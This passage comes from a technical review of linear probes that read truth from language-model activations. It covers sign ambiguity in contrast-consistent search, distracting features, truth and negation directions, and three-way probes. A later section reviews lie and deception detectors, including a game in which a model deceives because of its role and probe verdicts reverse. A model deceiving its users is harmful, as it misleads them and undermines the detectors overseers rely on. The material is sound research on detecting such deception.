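With this correction, reversing the probe never changes the loss.

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference d = h̃⁺ − h̃⁻ for each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This top principal component is the unit vector *v* that maximises

(v·d₁)² + (v·d₂)² + … + (v·dₙ)²

Replacing *v* with −*v* changes the sign inside each square but not the sum, so here the ambiguity is always exact. Swapping the two members of any pair doesn't change the sum either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses this fact to find a truth axis that needs only one labelled bit to orient it. More elaborate versions have the same sign ambiguity. For example, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts CCS as a search for eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary.

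Training without labels could produce either a probe or its reverse, which swaps every yes and no. If one is 95 percent accurate, the other is 5 percent accurate. Burns and colleagues score both versions on the test labels and report the better accuracy, which here is 95 percent whichever version training produced. This fairly measures how well the axis separates true from false, but it overstates the accuracy that someone could expect without labels to tell them which version to use.

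Choosing the sign can also make a poor axis look more accurate than it is. Fry and colleagues tested probes with random weights on four sets of activations and five datasets. The random probes averaged 64 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for CCS, 73 percent for the top principal component and 87 percent for a probe trained with labels. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, so the random probes would have averaged about 50 percent without the choice of sign.

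### Ways to fix the sign

The simplest remedy is to label a few questions and keep the version of the probe that gets more of them right. If the better version is 95 percent accurate, labelling one question identifies it 95 percent of the time, and a majority vote over three identifies it about 99 percent of the time. If it is only 60 percent accurate, identifying it 98 percent of the time takes about a hundred labels. These figures assume that the labels are correct and that the labelled questions resemble the ones the probe will be used on. If humans can label only easy questions, they have to assume that the sign is the same on hard ones.

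Burns and colleagues suggest a way to identify which side of the probe is true that in principle needs no labels. Suppose the probe separates true statements from false ones and puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" on opposite sides. Then one of them is false, so "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" must be false, and the side it falls on is the false side. Replacing "and" with "or" gives a true statement, which provides a second check. This works because "and" treats true and false differently, while negation only swaps them.

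The conjunction method assumes that the model computes the truth of the compound statement and represents it on the same axis as the truth of the simple statements. It also assumes that this axis represents truth. If the axis instead represented what some character believes, the method would identify the end that corresponds to statements the character accepts, because a sensible character's beliefs follow the same logic.

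Representation engineering, a family of methods for reading and steering models, instead uses a contrast in which researchers know which side is which. They might collect activations under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, find the main axis of difference, and call the honest end positive. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) lists one such probe alongside CCS as unsupervised, but the honest and dishonest labels still determine the sign, even if they aren't used to find the axis. This approach assumes that the instruction moves activations along the same axis, and in the same direction, as the truth of a statement. That assumption could fail if a model represents "I have been told to be honest" separately from "this sentence is true".

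Questions with more than two options give another clue about which end is true. If one of four answers is correct, and correct and incorrect answers score 1 and 0, subtracting the question's average leaves 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The true end is therefore the one with a single, distant point. This doesn't work with two options, because the values are 0.5 and −0.5, which are equally far from zero. The clue can also mislead, since a single absurd option among four plausible ones may be the one that stands out.

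### When the axis is not truth

Fixing the sign only helps if the axis represents truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss cannot guarantee this. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, and let *f* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now set

p⁺ = f

p⁻ = 1 − f

The outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. The probe's answer to each question would depend only on whether the question contains a k.

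Their second theorem extends the sign ambiguity from the whole dataset to individual questions. With the corrected loss, changing *p* to 1 − *p* for both halves of a pair leaves that pair's loss unchanged. Reversing a probe's answers to any set of questions therefore doesn't affect the total loss, so any probe can be turned into another that gives any desired list of answers at the same loss.

The theorems do not show that training will find such a probe. A linear probe cannot reverse its answers to arbitrary individual questions, and it can use only what is linearly readable from the activations. Burns and colleagues could reply that truth is one of the few properties that both meet the logical rule and are easy to read. This depends on the model and the texts, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

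In the first experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, with the same word in both members of a pair. The methods trained without labels classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50 percent, with the added words. The top principal component and a clustering method separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS gave mixed results over 50 random starting points, but a substantial number of its probes identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy. Probes trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the sentiment was still linearly readable.

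A second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave a randomly chosen verdict on the review as hers. The methods trained without labels mostly predicted Alice's verdict rather than the review's actual sentiment. The effect was weaker in another model, an instruction-tuned version of T5, and became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

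The probes may be reading a simulated person's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler possibility. Each text contains Alice's verdict and then a proposed answer, so the probe may only detect whether the two words match. In either case the probe has found the wrong axis, and a user who saw only the low loss would not know.

Labels do distinguish a wrong axis from a wrong sign:

| Probe | Accuracy as found | Accuracy after reversal |
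|---|---|---|
| Truth axis, right sign | 95% | 5% |
| Truth axis, wrong sign | 5% | 95% |
| Unrelated axis, such as "Banana" or "Shed" | 50% | 50% |

If a probe is 5 percent accurate, swapping its "true" and "false" outputs makes it 95 percent accurate. Swapping doesn't help a probe that is 50 percent accurate, so the researcher needs to find a different direction.

A third experiment shows how the two failures can look alike. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and half the texts were about companies. In the prompt's opening examples, Alice answered correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues fixed each probe's sign using only the texts on other topics. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while CCS did relatively well on the other topics. The other methods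 trained without labels stayed accurate on all topics, including companies.

If such a probe were right on 95 percent of the other texts and 5 percent of the company texts, its overall accuracy would be 50 percent, exactly like that of a probe for an unrelated word. Only separate scores for the two groups would reveal that the sign changes between them. A handful of labels from one group would fix the sign there and leave it wrong in the other. (Negated statements can cause a similar reversal.)

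### Removing the distraction

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove distracting features before training the probe. They explain that a word appearing in both halves of a pair can still affect the difference between them, because a model may represent combinations, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", as features of their own. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" activation minus the "negative" one is 2 for every "Banana" prompt and −2 for every "Shed" prompt. These differences average to zero, so ordinary normalisation leaves them in place. If truth contributes only 1 or −1, the distracting feature has greater variance than truth does.

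Their remedy, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and normalises each group separately. In the example, the "Banana" group has an average difference of 2 and the "Shed" group −2, so subtracting these averages removes the distraction. The difference between true and false remains as long as each group contains both kinds of answer. The grouping should not depend on truth, because each pair contains one true and one false text, whose effects cancel in the average.

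Laurito and colleagues repeated the first two experiments on Mistral-7B, with these accuracies at classifying the reviews:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

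The improvement is large for random words but uneven for Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found that her opinion had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had found. They could not reproduce the experiment about companies on any of three models.

Cluster normalisation doesn't help when the wording of the prompt changes what CCS, the unlabelled method, finds. On a set of true and false claims, CCS was 66 percent accurate with a plain prompt and 76 percent accurate with one that introduced a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65 and 76 percent. A probe trained with labels was 81 percent accurate with both prompts, so the information was equally readable in each case, and CCS's accuracy differed because it found a different direction with each prompt.

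### Later attempts

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test on Llama 3.1 models. The smaller model received pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, with a remark that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that the methods follow whichever feature is most prominent. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve accuracy when the professor's remark was present.

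The distraction can already be present in the data. Canavan and colleagues also used politicians' statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every unsupervised method except ensembles of principal components made predictions that agreed more with the labels for political leaning than with those for accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the assumption that true and false examples are equally common. If training uses only correct solutions, or only incorrect ones, normalisation should remove truth from the data. Training only on correct solutions did make CCS and the top principal component significantly worse, but training only on incorrect ones left them as good as before or better, which they call surprising. The prediction assumes that truth contributes the same fixed amount to the activations for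 every text, which is evidently not the case in practice.

Other methods use the model's own words instead of a direction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. It reached 77 percent on maths problems, against 67 for CCS, and 91 percent on questions that invite common misconceptions, against 63. The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better choice of sign. Methods that read the model's probabilities for words such as "True" and "False" need no separate choice of sign, because the words determine it. But they depend on the model using those words correctly, which CCS was meant to avoid.

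*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares the correct option in a multiple-choice question with the incorrect ones, using questions that the model answered correctly. A version without labels takes the top principal component and finds a similar direction. The paper argues that comparing options within one question addresses the concern that a probe may pick up prominent but irrelevant features. That seems too optimistic for the version without labels, since CCS also compares two answers to the same question and still found Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

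Polarity-aware CCS, from Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, checks whether a probe treats opposed statements consistently. The researchers pair a harmful claim, such as that some group is inferior, with a safe one, such as its negation. They add "Yes" and "No" to both and combine the four outputs into a contradiction index:

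CI = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

A high value means that the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.07 for rewording the pairs, so the index responds to negation.

The index does not show which claim the model accepts. In an illustration by Sadiekh and colleagues, a probe that accepts the safe claim outputs 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe claim, and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, which gives an index of 0.17. A probe that accepts the harmful claim outputs 0.14 and 0.86 for the safe claim, and 0.91 and 0.09 for the harmful one, which gives an index of 0.20. Exactly reversing the first probe would leave its index at 0.17. An auditor who wants to know whether a model endorses the harmful claim still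 has to determine the probe's sign by other means.

Some statements are neither true nor false. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objective answer, and looked for methods that would give the opinions intermediate scores. None of the methods that worked without labels for these tasks did this well. All of them scored below 60 percent on a measure of relative confidence that equals 50 percent when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. This is unsurprising for CCS, because its confidence term rewards a probe for giving every pair extreme scores, even when both answers should score in the middle.

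## Is falsehood represented as the reverse of truth?

Contrast-consistent search assumes that a statement and its negation have opposite values on one axis. Researchers have tested this directly with labeled statements and found that an axis often separates true statements from false ones very well, as long as the sentences are all of one kind. Adding "not" to the sentences can reverse which end of the axis the true ones are on, and sentences about things a model has no information on do not fall in the middle.

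### Axes that align, cross and reverse

For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote several sets of short, uncontroversial statements. Each set follows one template, as in "The city of Paris is in France", and a companion set adds "not" to the same sentences. Other sets contain translations of Spanish words or statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

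To find where a model represents a statement's truth value, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. They then replaced its activations one at a time with those it computes when the city is Toronto. Replacing some of the activations over the statement's last word and full stop shifted the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Neither token names the city, so these activations probably summarise the whole statement, and Marks and Tegmark used them for their later measurements.

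In the two larger models, true and false statements within each set separated clearly along the main directions of variation. The direction separating true from false was often, but not always, similar across sets. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Within the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned in later layers.

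Marks and Tegmark suggest that some of these axes represent close association rather than truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. An association axis would therefore separate true from false statements in both the affirmative and the negated sets, but in opposite directions.

They also compared ways of finding a direction. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, can miss the direction along which truth changes the activation. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) or subtracts it, and the topic of the statement adds varying multiples of (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) then cancel the topic and read truth perfectly, but adding (1, −1) to an activation would change more than truth. The difference in means is a multiple of (1, 0), provided topic and truth are unrelated. Marks and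 Tegmark call a probe built on it a mass-mean probe. When the new statements resemble the training set, they correct it with Σ, the covariance of the activations within each class:

score(h) = vᵀΣ⁻¹h

This uses *v* as the displacement and Σ⁻¹*v* as the rule for measuring.

The difference affected how well they could change the model's labels for the Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means that adding the direction had no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction found from the affirmative city statements scored 0.13 with logistic regression and 0.77 with the difference in means. Adding the negated statements to the training data raised these scores to 0.33 and 0.85.

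A direction can score well by tracking how probable a statement is rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark also took a mass-mean direction from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, and it scored 0.70. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish set, so this test can hardly tell them apart. Other sets can, such as the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance where truth and probability conflict, so the models represent something about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

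*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason why a network trained to predict text would represent truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, then knowing whether the preceding statements were true helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised the individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

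### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the turning axis with two directions:

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t_G* depends only on truth. The second direction, *t_P*, reverses its relation to truth when the statement is negated. If researchers compute the mean *μ* separately for affirmative and negated statements, *μ* includes whatever "not" adds regardless of truth.

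Suppose that *μ* is zero, *t_G* is (1, 0) and *t_P* is (0, 2). The difference in means for affirmative statements alone is (2, 4), which has the same direction as (1, 2). The table gives the scores of a probe with weights (1, 2) and a probe with weights (1, 0).

| Statement | τ | p | τp | Activation | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
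| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. It misclassifies the negated statements because *t_P* is longer than *t_G*. If the two were equally long, all negated statements would score zero, and if *t_G* were longer, the probe would classify them correctly, but with a smaller margin than it does affirmative ones.

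Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes the probe. The true statements then average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so *t_P* cancels and the difference in means gives the weights (1, 0). With this method, more than three eighths of the training statements in the example must be negated before "Paris is not in Spain" gets a positive score. A probe that maximizes the gap between the classes would need only one true and one false negated statement, or more if the activations are noisy.

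Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better after training on statements and their opposites, mostly because they improved on other negated statements. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, TTPD, that estimates both directions. According to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, it classifies simple statements with 94 percent accuracy, and the two-dimensional pattern appears in both LLaMA and Gemma models.

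The formula puts true and false at equal distances on either side of *μ*. This is weak evidence that a model represents falsehood as the reverse of truth, because subtracting the average of any two classes makes them look like opposites.

### An exclusive-or feature

The product *τp* is an exclusive or (XOR), a feature that is present when exactly one of two others is. It is +1 when a statement is true or negated, but not both. A linear probe cannot recover *τp* from activations that are only the sum of a truth component and a polarity component. The probe's scores for the two kinds of statement with *τp* = +1 would have the same total as its scores for the two kinds with *τp* = −1, so it could not make the first pair positive and the second pair negative. If a linear probe does recover *τp*, the activations must contain a further component.

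In the online discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, contributors debate why probes for XORs succeed even for pairs of features with no evident connection. Models may compute many combinations of features in case some prove useful. Another possible explanation is interference between features that share parts of the network. The representation of one may change slightly when the other is present, and a probe can pick up that change. The size of the effect is also uncertain. One contributor's probes identified a name and the sentiment of a product review with over 90 percent accuracy each, but their XOR with at most 75 percent. Another contributor points out that computing a plain "or" would also give about 75 percent.

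Truth and negation have a simpler explanation. In the table, *τp* is +1 exactly when the sentence mentions Paris together with France. It therefore matches Marks and Tegmark's "close association", which a model could retrieve without processing "not". On this account, truth is the XOR of association and negation, which the model has to compute from the two, so it should appear in later layers.

The same problem can arise with any feature that is constant in the training data. A reader of *Truth is Universal* asked whether *t_G* might itself be a combination, such as truth XOR "the text is in French", which would make the probe fail on French text. According to the reply, nobody can test every such change, but *t_G* still worked on new topics, new types of statement, and statements ending in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop.

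### Layers, tasks and instructions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe with the wrong sign.

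In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on new affirmative ones from layer 4 onwards. On their negations its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it recovered in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions:

| Layer | Along t_P | Along t_G |
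|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |

After that, *t_G* became dominant and *t_P* weakened. This fits the idea that the model retrieves an association before it computes whether a statement is true. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the computation, not a fixed property of the model.

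The choice of layer matters to an earlier disagreement over whether transfer fails because of the model or the probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did better than chance on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the models, arguing that more capable ones represent truth more consistently. But they tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong and transfer should be about as likely to fail as to succeed. Probes on a later layer of the same model might have done better than chance on all six topics.

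How truth is represented also depends on the task. Truth became readable early for simple facts, but much later for arithmetic and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version of this counting task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version itself, so truth was still readable there but along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model solves the two-city version by checking each city instead of counting.

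Asking the model to judge a statement changes the direction too. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, probes trained on the two versions were almost perpendicular in early and middle layers. But at layer 25, the question made some probes more general. A probe trained on equations with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, transferred only weakly to simple facts when the statements were bare, but its AUROC on them averaged 0.96 with an instruction.

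### How much of truth lies along one axis?

Vicidomini reports an especially clear reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. An axis derived from affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where *t_G* reached 0.954. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, *t_P* is about 1.6 times as long as *t_G*, so the numbers in the table above are plausible.

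When the sentence pairs included both affirmative and negated statements, Vicidomini's label-free axis had a cosine of 0.959 with *t_P* and only 0.157 with *t_G*. The single label that sets the axis's sign can't fix this, because with either sign the axis will classify statements of one polarity correctly and those of the other incorrectly.

With affirmative sentences only, Vicidomini compared the label-free axis with a linear probe trained on labels. The figures are AUROC in the same model.

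| Statements | Label-free axis | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The gap between the columns shows that the axis of greatest difference is not the best direction for reading truth, especially in mixed material. Vicidomini takes it as a sign that truth needs more dimensions when the model knows less or the material is more varied, but a linear probe also reads along a single direction, so the gap does not establish how many dimensions truth needs.

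The link between the gap and knowledge is also doubtful. Across 14 models, the gap on CounterFact ranged from 0.007 to 0.150. Vicidomini states that within each model family, models that know more of the facts have smaller gaps. The Llama models fit this, but in the Granite family, the model that completed 34 percent of the facts correctly had a slightly larger gap than the one that completed 26 percent. In the Gemma family, the gap was 0.098 for the model that completed 36 percent and 0.007 for the one that completed 34 percent.

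### Wording that reverses between datasets

A probe can fall below chance on a new dataset even if the model's representation of truth has not reversed, because a clue in the wording may correlate with truth in the opposite direction there. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures such clues by training classifiers on the words and letter sequences of each statement, without a language model. Their accuracy provides a baseline for what can be achieved from the text alone.

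Baseline accuracy was near 50 percent for most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but 99 percent for "larger than" statements and 97 percent for "smaller than" statements. A high first number usually makes a "larger than" statement true, so a classifier can learn the number and ignore the comparison. In the "smaller than" set, a high first number usually makes the statement false.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text alone | 13-billion model | 70-billion model |
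|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

The last two columns show the accuracies of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes. In the first row, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe did little better than the text classifier, so it may have detected the size of the first number. This could also explain the opposite axes that Marks and Tegmark saw in that model.

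In the second row, the classifier had partly memorised which city goes with which country. The negated set repeats every pair with its label reversed, so the memorised answers were wrong there. A similar accident explains why, in the discussion of XOR features, probes on a network with scrambled weights scored well below 50 percent. If "India" occurs mostly in true statements in the training part of a small balanced dataset, it must occur mostly in false ones in the remainder. When a probe scores below chance, researchers should therefore check the text for such patterns before concluding that the model's truth axis has reversed.

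The bottom two rows are the best evidence for truth directions, because the probes were nearly perfect even though wording was useless for telling true statements from false ones. Both rows used balanced training data. In the second row, the 70-billion-parameter model did much worse than the smaller one, so larger models do not always generalise better.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

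A two-way probe classifies a statement as true or false by the sign of a single number. It will label even "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", whose names are invented, as one or the other, because the number will almost never be exactly zero. Researchers can reserve a band around zero for "neither", but this works only if such statements fall inside the band, and training on true and false statements alone doesn't train the probe to place them there.

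*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) defines "true", "false" and "neither" by what a model has learned. A statement is true if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough to pass a threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if both fall short. For example, if a model's training text never mentioned Bissau, its knowledge might support neither "Bissau is in Congo" nor "Bissau is not in Congo".

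These definitions alone do not rule out a single axis. If support is an ordinary probability, the probabilities of a statement and its negation always add up to one, and "neither" means that both are intermediate. Experiments are needed to determine whether such statements lie in the middle of the axis.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets, with 7,252 statements about cities, 6,903 about medicines and 8,500 about the meanings of words. Each contains affirmative and negated statements, and the "neither" statements use invented names. Their probe, sAwMIL, reads every token instead of only the last. It treats a statement as a bag of activations, of which only a few may carry the verdict, an approach called multiple-instance learning. Training has three steps:

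1. A first classifier learns to separate whole bags, such as true statements from all others.
2. The tokens it scores highest get a positive label, provided they come after the point where the statement becomes true or false. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" qualifies. All other tokens get a negative label.
3. A second classifier learns from these labelled tokens.

The procedure yields separate probes for true, false and neither, and a further step turns their three scores into probabilities. Conformal prediction then uses held-out statements to convert these probabilities into a set of labels that includes the correct one with a chosen frequency, say 90 percent, as long as new statements resemble the held-out ones. A set with two labels means that the scores don't rule out either one.

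Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, sAwMIL transferred to new topics better than the other probes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added conformal prediction to the two-way probes and counted any statement without a single clear label as "neither". Even then, these probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. So the statements did not gather in the middle of the true–false axis, where we would expect them if truth were a simple signed variable. However, the statements use invented words, so a probe for "neither" could partly be detecting unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say these stand-ins for missing knowledge need further validation.

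They also conclude that falsehood is not represented as the reverse of truth, because the "is true" and "is false" directions were not exact opposites. The effective rank of the two directions, which is 1 if they lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long, was 1.73 for an ordinary three-way classifier and 1.93 for sAwMIL.

These numbers are weak evidence about whether true and false are opposites, because each probe must also exclude the third class. If true is at (1, 0), false at (−1, 0) and neither at (0, 1), then true and false are exact opposites. But the direction from the mean of the other two classes to "true" is (1.5, −0.5), the direction to "false" is (−1.5, −0.5), and their cosine is only −0.8. For three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the cosine is −0.5, which gives an effective rank of 1.93 by the usual formula. The result is still good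 evidence that "neither" lies off the true–false line.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the models along several directions and measured how much more this affected the correct answer than a random answer. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's "is true" direction, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark had found the difference in means most effective, but they compared it with different methods and changed the activations at the end of the statement, after the answer had appeared.

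### False statements and lies

A false statement can be an honest mistake. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2024) define a lie by a language model as a false statement that it outputs when it has an incentive to, despite demonstrably "knowing" the truth. Marks and Tegmark exclude deception from what they call truth, so they don't cover an insincere "I like that plan." A model that answers "Paris is in Egypt" when asked for a wrong answer is complying with the request, although the sentence is false.

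A truth probe can still help catch lies, because it may show that a model has written a sentence it represents as false. On 52 scenarios from Pacchiardi and colleagues in which models lied, TTPD was 95 percent accurate, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression and 73 percent for contrast-consistent search. But the probe might also flag a character's false claim in a story.

Deception probes are usually trained on the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions, as in representation engineering. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier truth, lie-detection and deception probes on a dataset of personas that contradict the facts. All eight are linear, so the comparison is mainly between kinds of training data. One of the deception probes was trained on true scientific facts under both instructions, so it may detect the instruction rather than falsehood.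 The truth probe was trained on bare statements and can perform poorly when they appear in a chat.

Some lies are about what the model itself knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) discusses a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest responses, part of which uses questions about hazardous subjects. Whether a response in that part is a lie depends on what the model knows, and only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected these lies. A probe for facts about the world is of little use on the answer "I don't know", because that answer can be true of one model and false of another. The paper therefore estimates a separate knowledge direction from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also criticizes benchmarks because they often fail to distinguish a lack of knowledge from deception.

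Evidence is mixed on whether truth directions generalize to deception, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) notes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives one reason a probe might fail, using a game in which a model's role determines whether it should answer correctly or deceive. Role takes the place of polarity in Bürger and colleagues' formula. When the model is an ally, the correct answer and the answer its role prescribes are the same, so a probe trained only on allies could learn either one. When the model deceives, the two answers are opposites. In that case, probes trained on allies still identified the correct answer in the middle layers, but their outputs reversed in later layers.

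A deceiving model may still represent the truth even when a probe's verdicts are reversed. In the table of statements about Paris, a probe with the weights (1, 2) gets every negated statement wrong, while one with the weights (1, 0) classifies every statement correctly from the same activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore recommends training truth probes on both compliant and deceptive contexts wherever labelled deceptive examples exist.

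## How do probes separate more than two exclusive classes?

To separate more than two exclusive classes, a probe usually computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For example, a probe for the source of a chat token would compute four scores, one each for the system, the user, the assistant and a tool. A probe for true and false statements computes a single number and uses its sign, which is enough because there are only two classes.

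### Only differences between classes count

A softmax probe has a set of weights and a constant for each class *k*:

sₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The outputs *pₖ* are positive and add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. Training adjusts the weights and constants to give the correct class a high probability.

Now add the same vector *u* to the weights of every class. Every score rises by *u*·*h*, so every exponential is multiplied by exp(*u*·*h*), and this factor cancels in the fraction. The predictions stay the same for every possible activation, so no amount of data can determine *u*. The data can determine only the differences between classes:

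log(pⱼ / pₖ) = (wⱼ − wₖ)·h + bⱼ − bₖ

The direction of a single class therefore depends on a convention. Some statisticians set the weights of one class to zero and measure the others against it. Others require the weights to add up to zero across classes. Training with a penalty on large weights makes them add up to zero automatically, as *A Blockwise Descent Algorithm for Group-penalized Multiresponse and Multinomial Regression* (2013) proves for one family of penalties. Without a penalty, plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the weights across classes, so each class direction depends partly on the random initial weights.

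Suppose a model represents pressure as a single number, and a probe for low, normal and high pressure has weights −4, 0 and 4. Adding 4 to each weight gives 0, 4 and 8 and leaves the predictions unchanged. The "normal" weight had no direction before and now points the same way as "high", but the difference between the "normal" and "high" weights is still 4. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) accordingly computes its steering directions from differences between class weights.

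With two classes, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s₁) gives

p₁ = σ((w₁ − w₂)·h + b₁ − b₂)

With two classes, the probe reduces to the ordinary signed probe with w = w₁ − w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors for the two classes. If these vectors must sum to zero, they equal *w*/2 and −*w*/2, so they point in exactly opposite directions whatever the classes are. The same is true of two class means after centring.

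### When one class lies between two others

Suppose low, normal and high pressure have activations of −1, 0 and 1, and the probe's scores are −4*h*, 2 and 4*h*.

| Activation | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 0 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| 1 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

The probe gets all three right, because "normal" has a constant of 2. Without that constant, "normal" would tie with the others at zero and lose everywhere else. (This is why a middle value could never become the likeliest in the earlier example of three tokens on a line, where the scores had no constants.)

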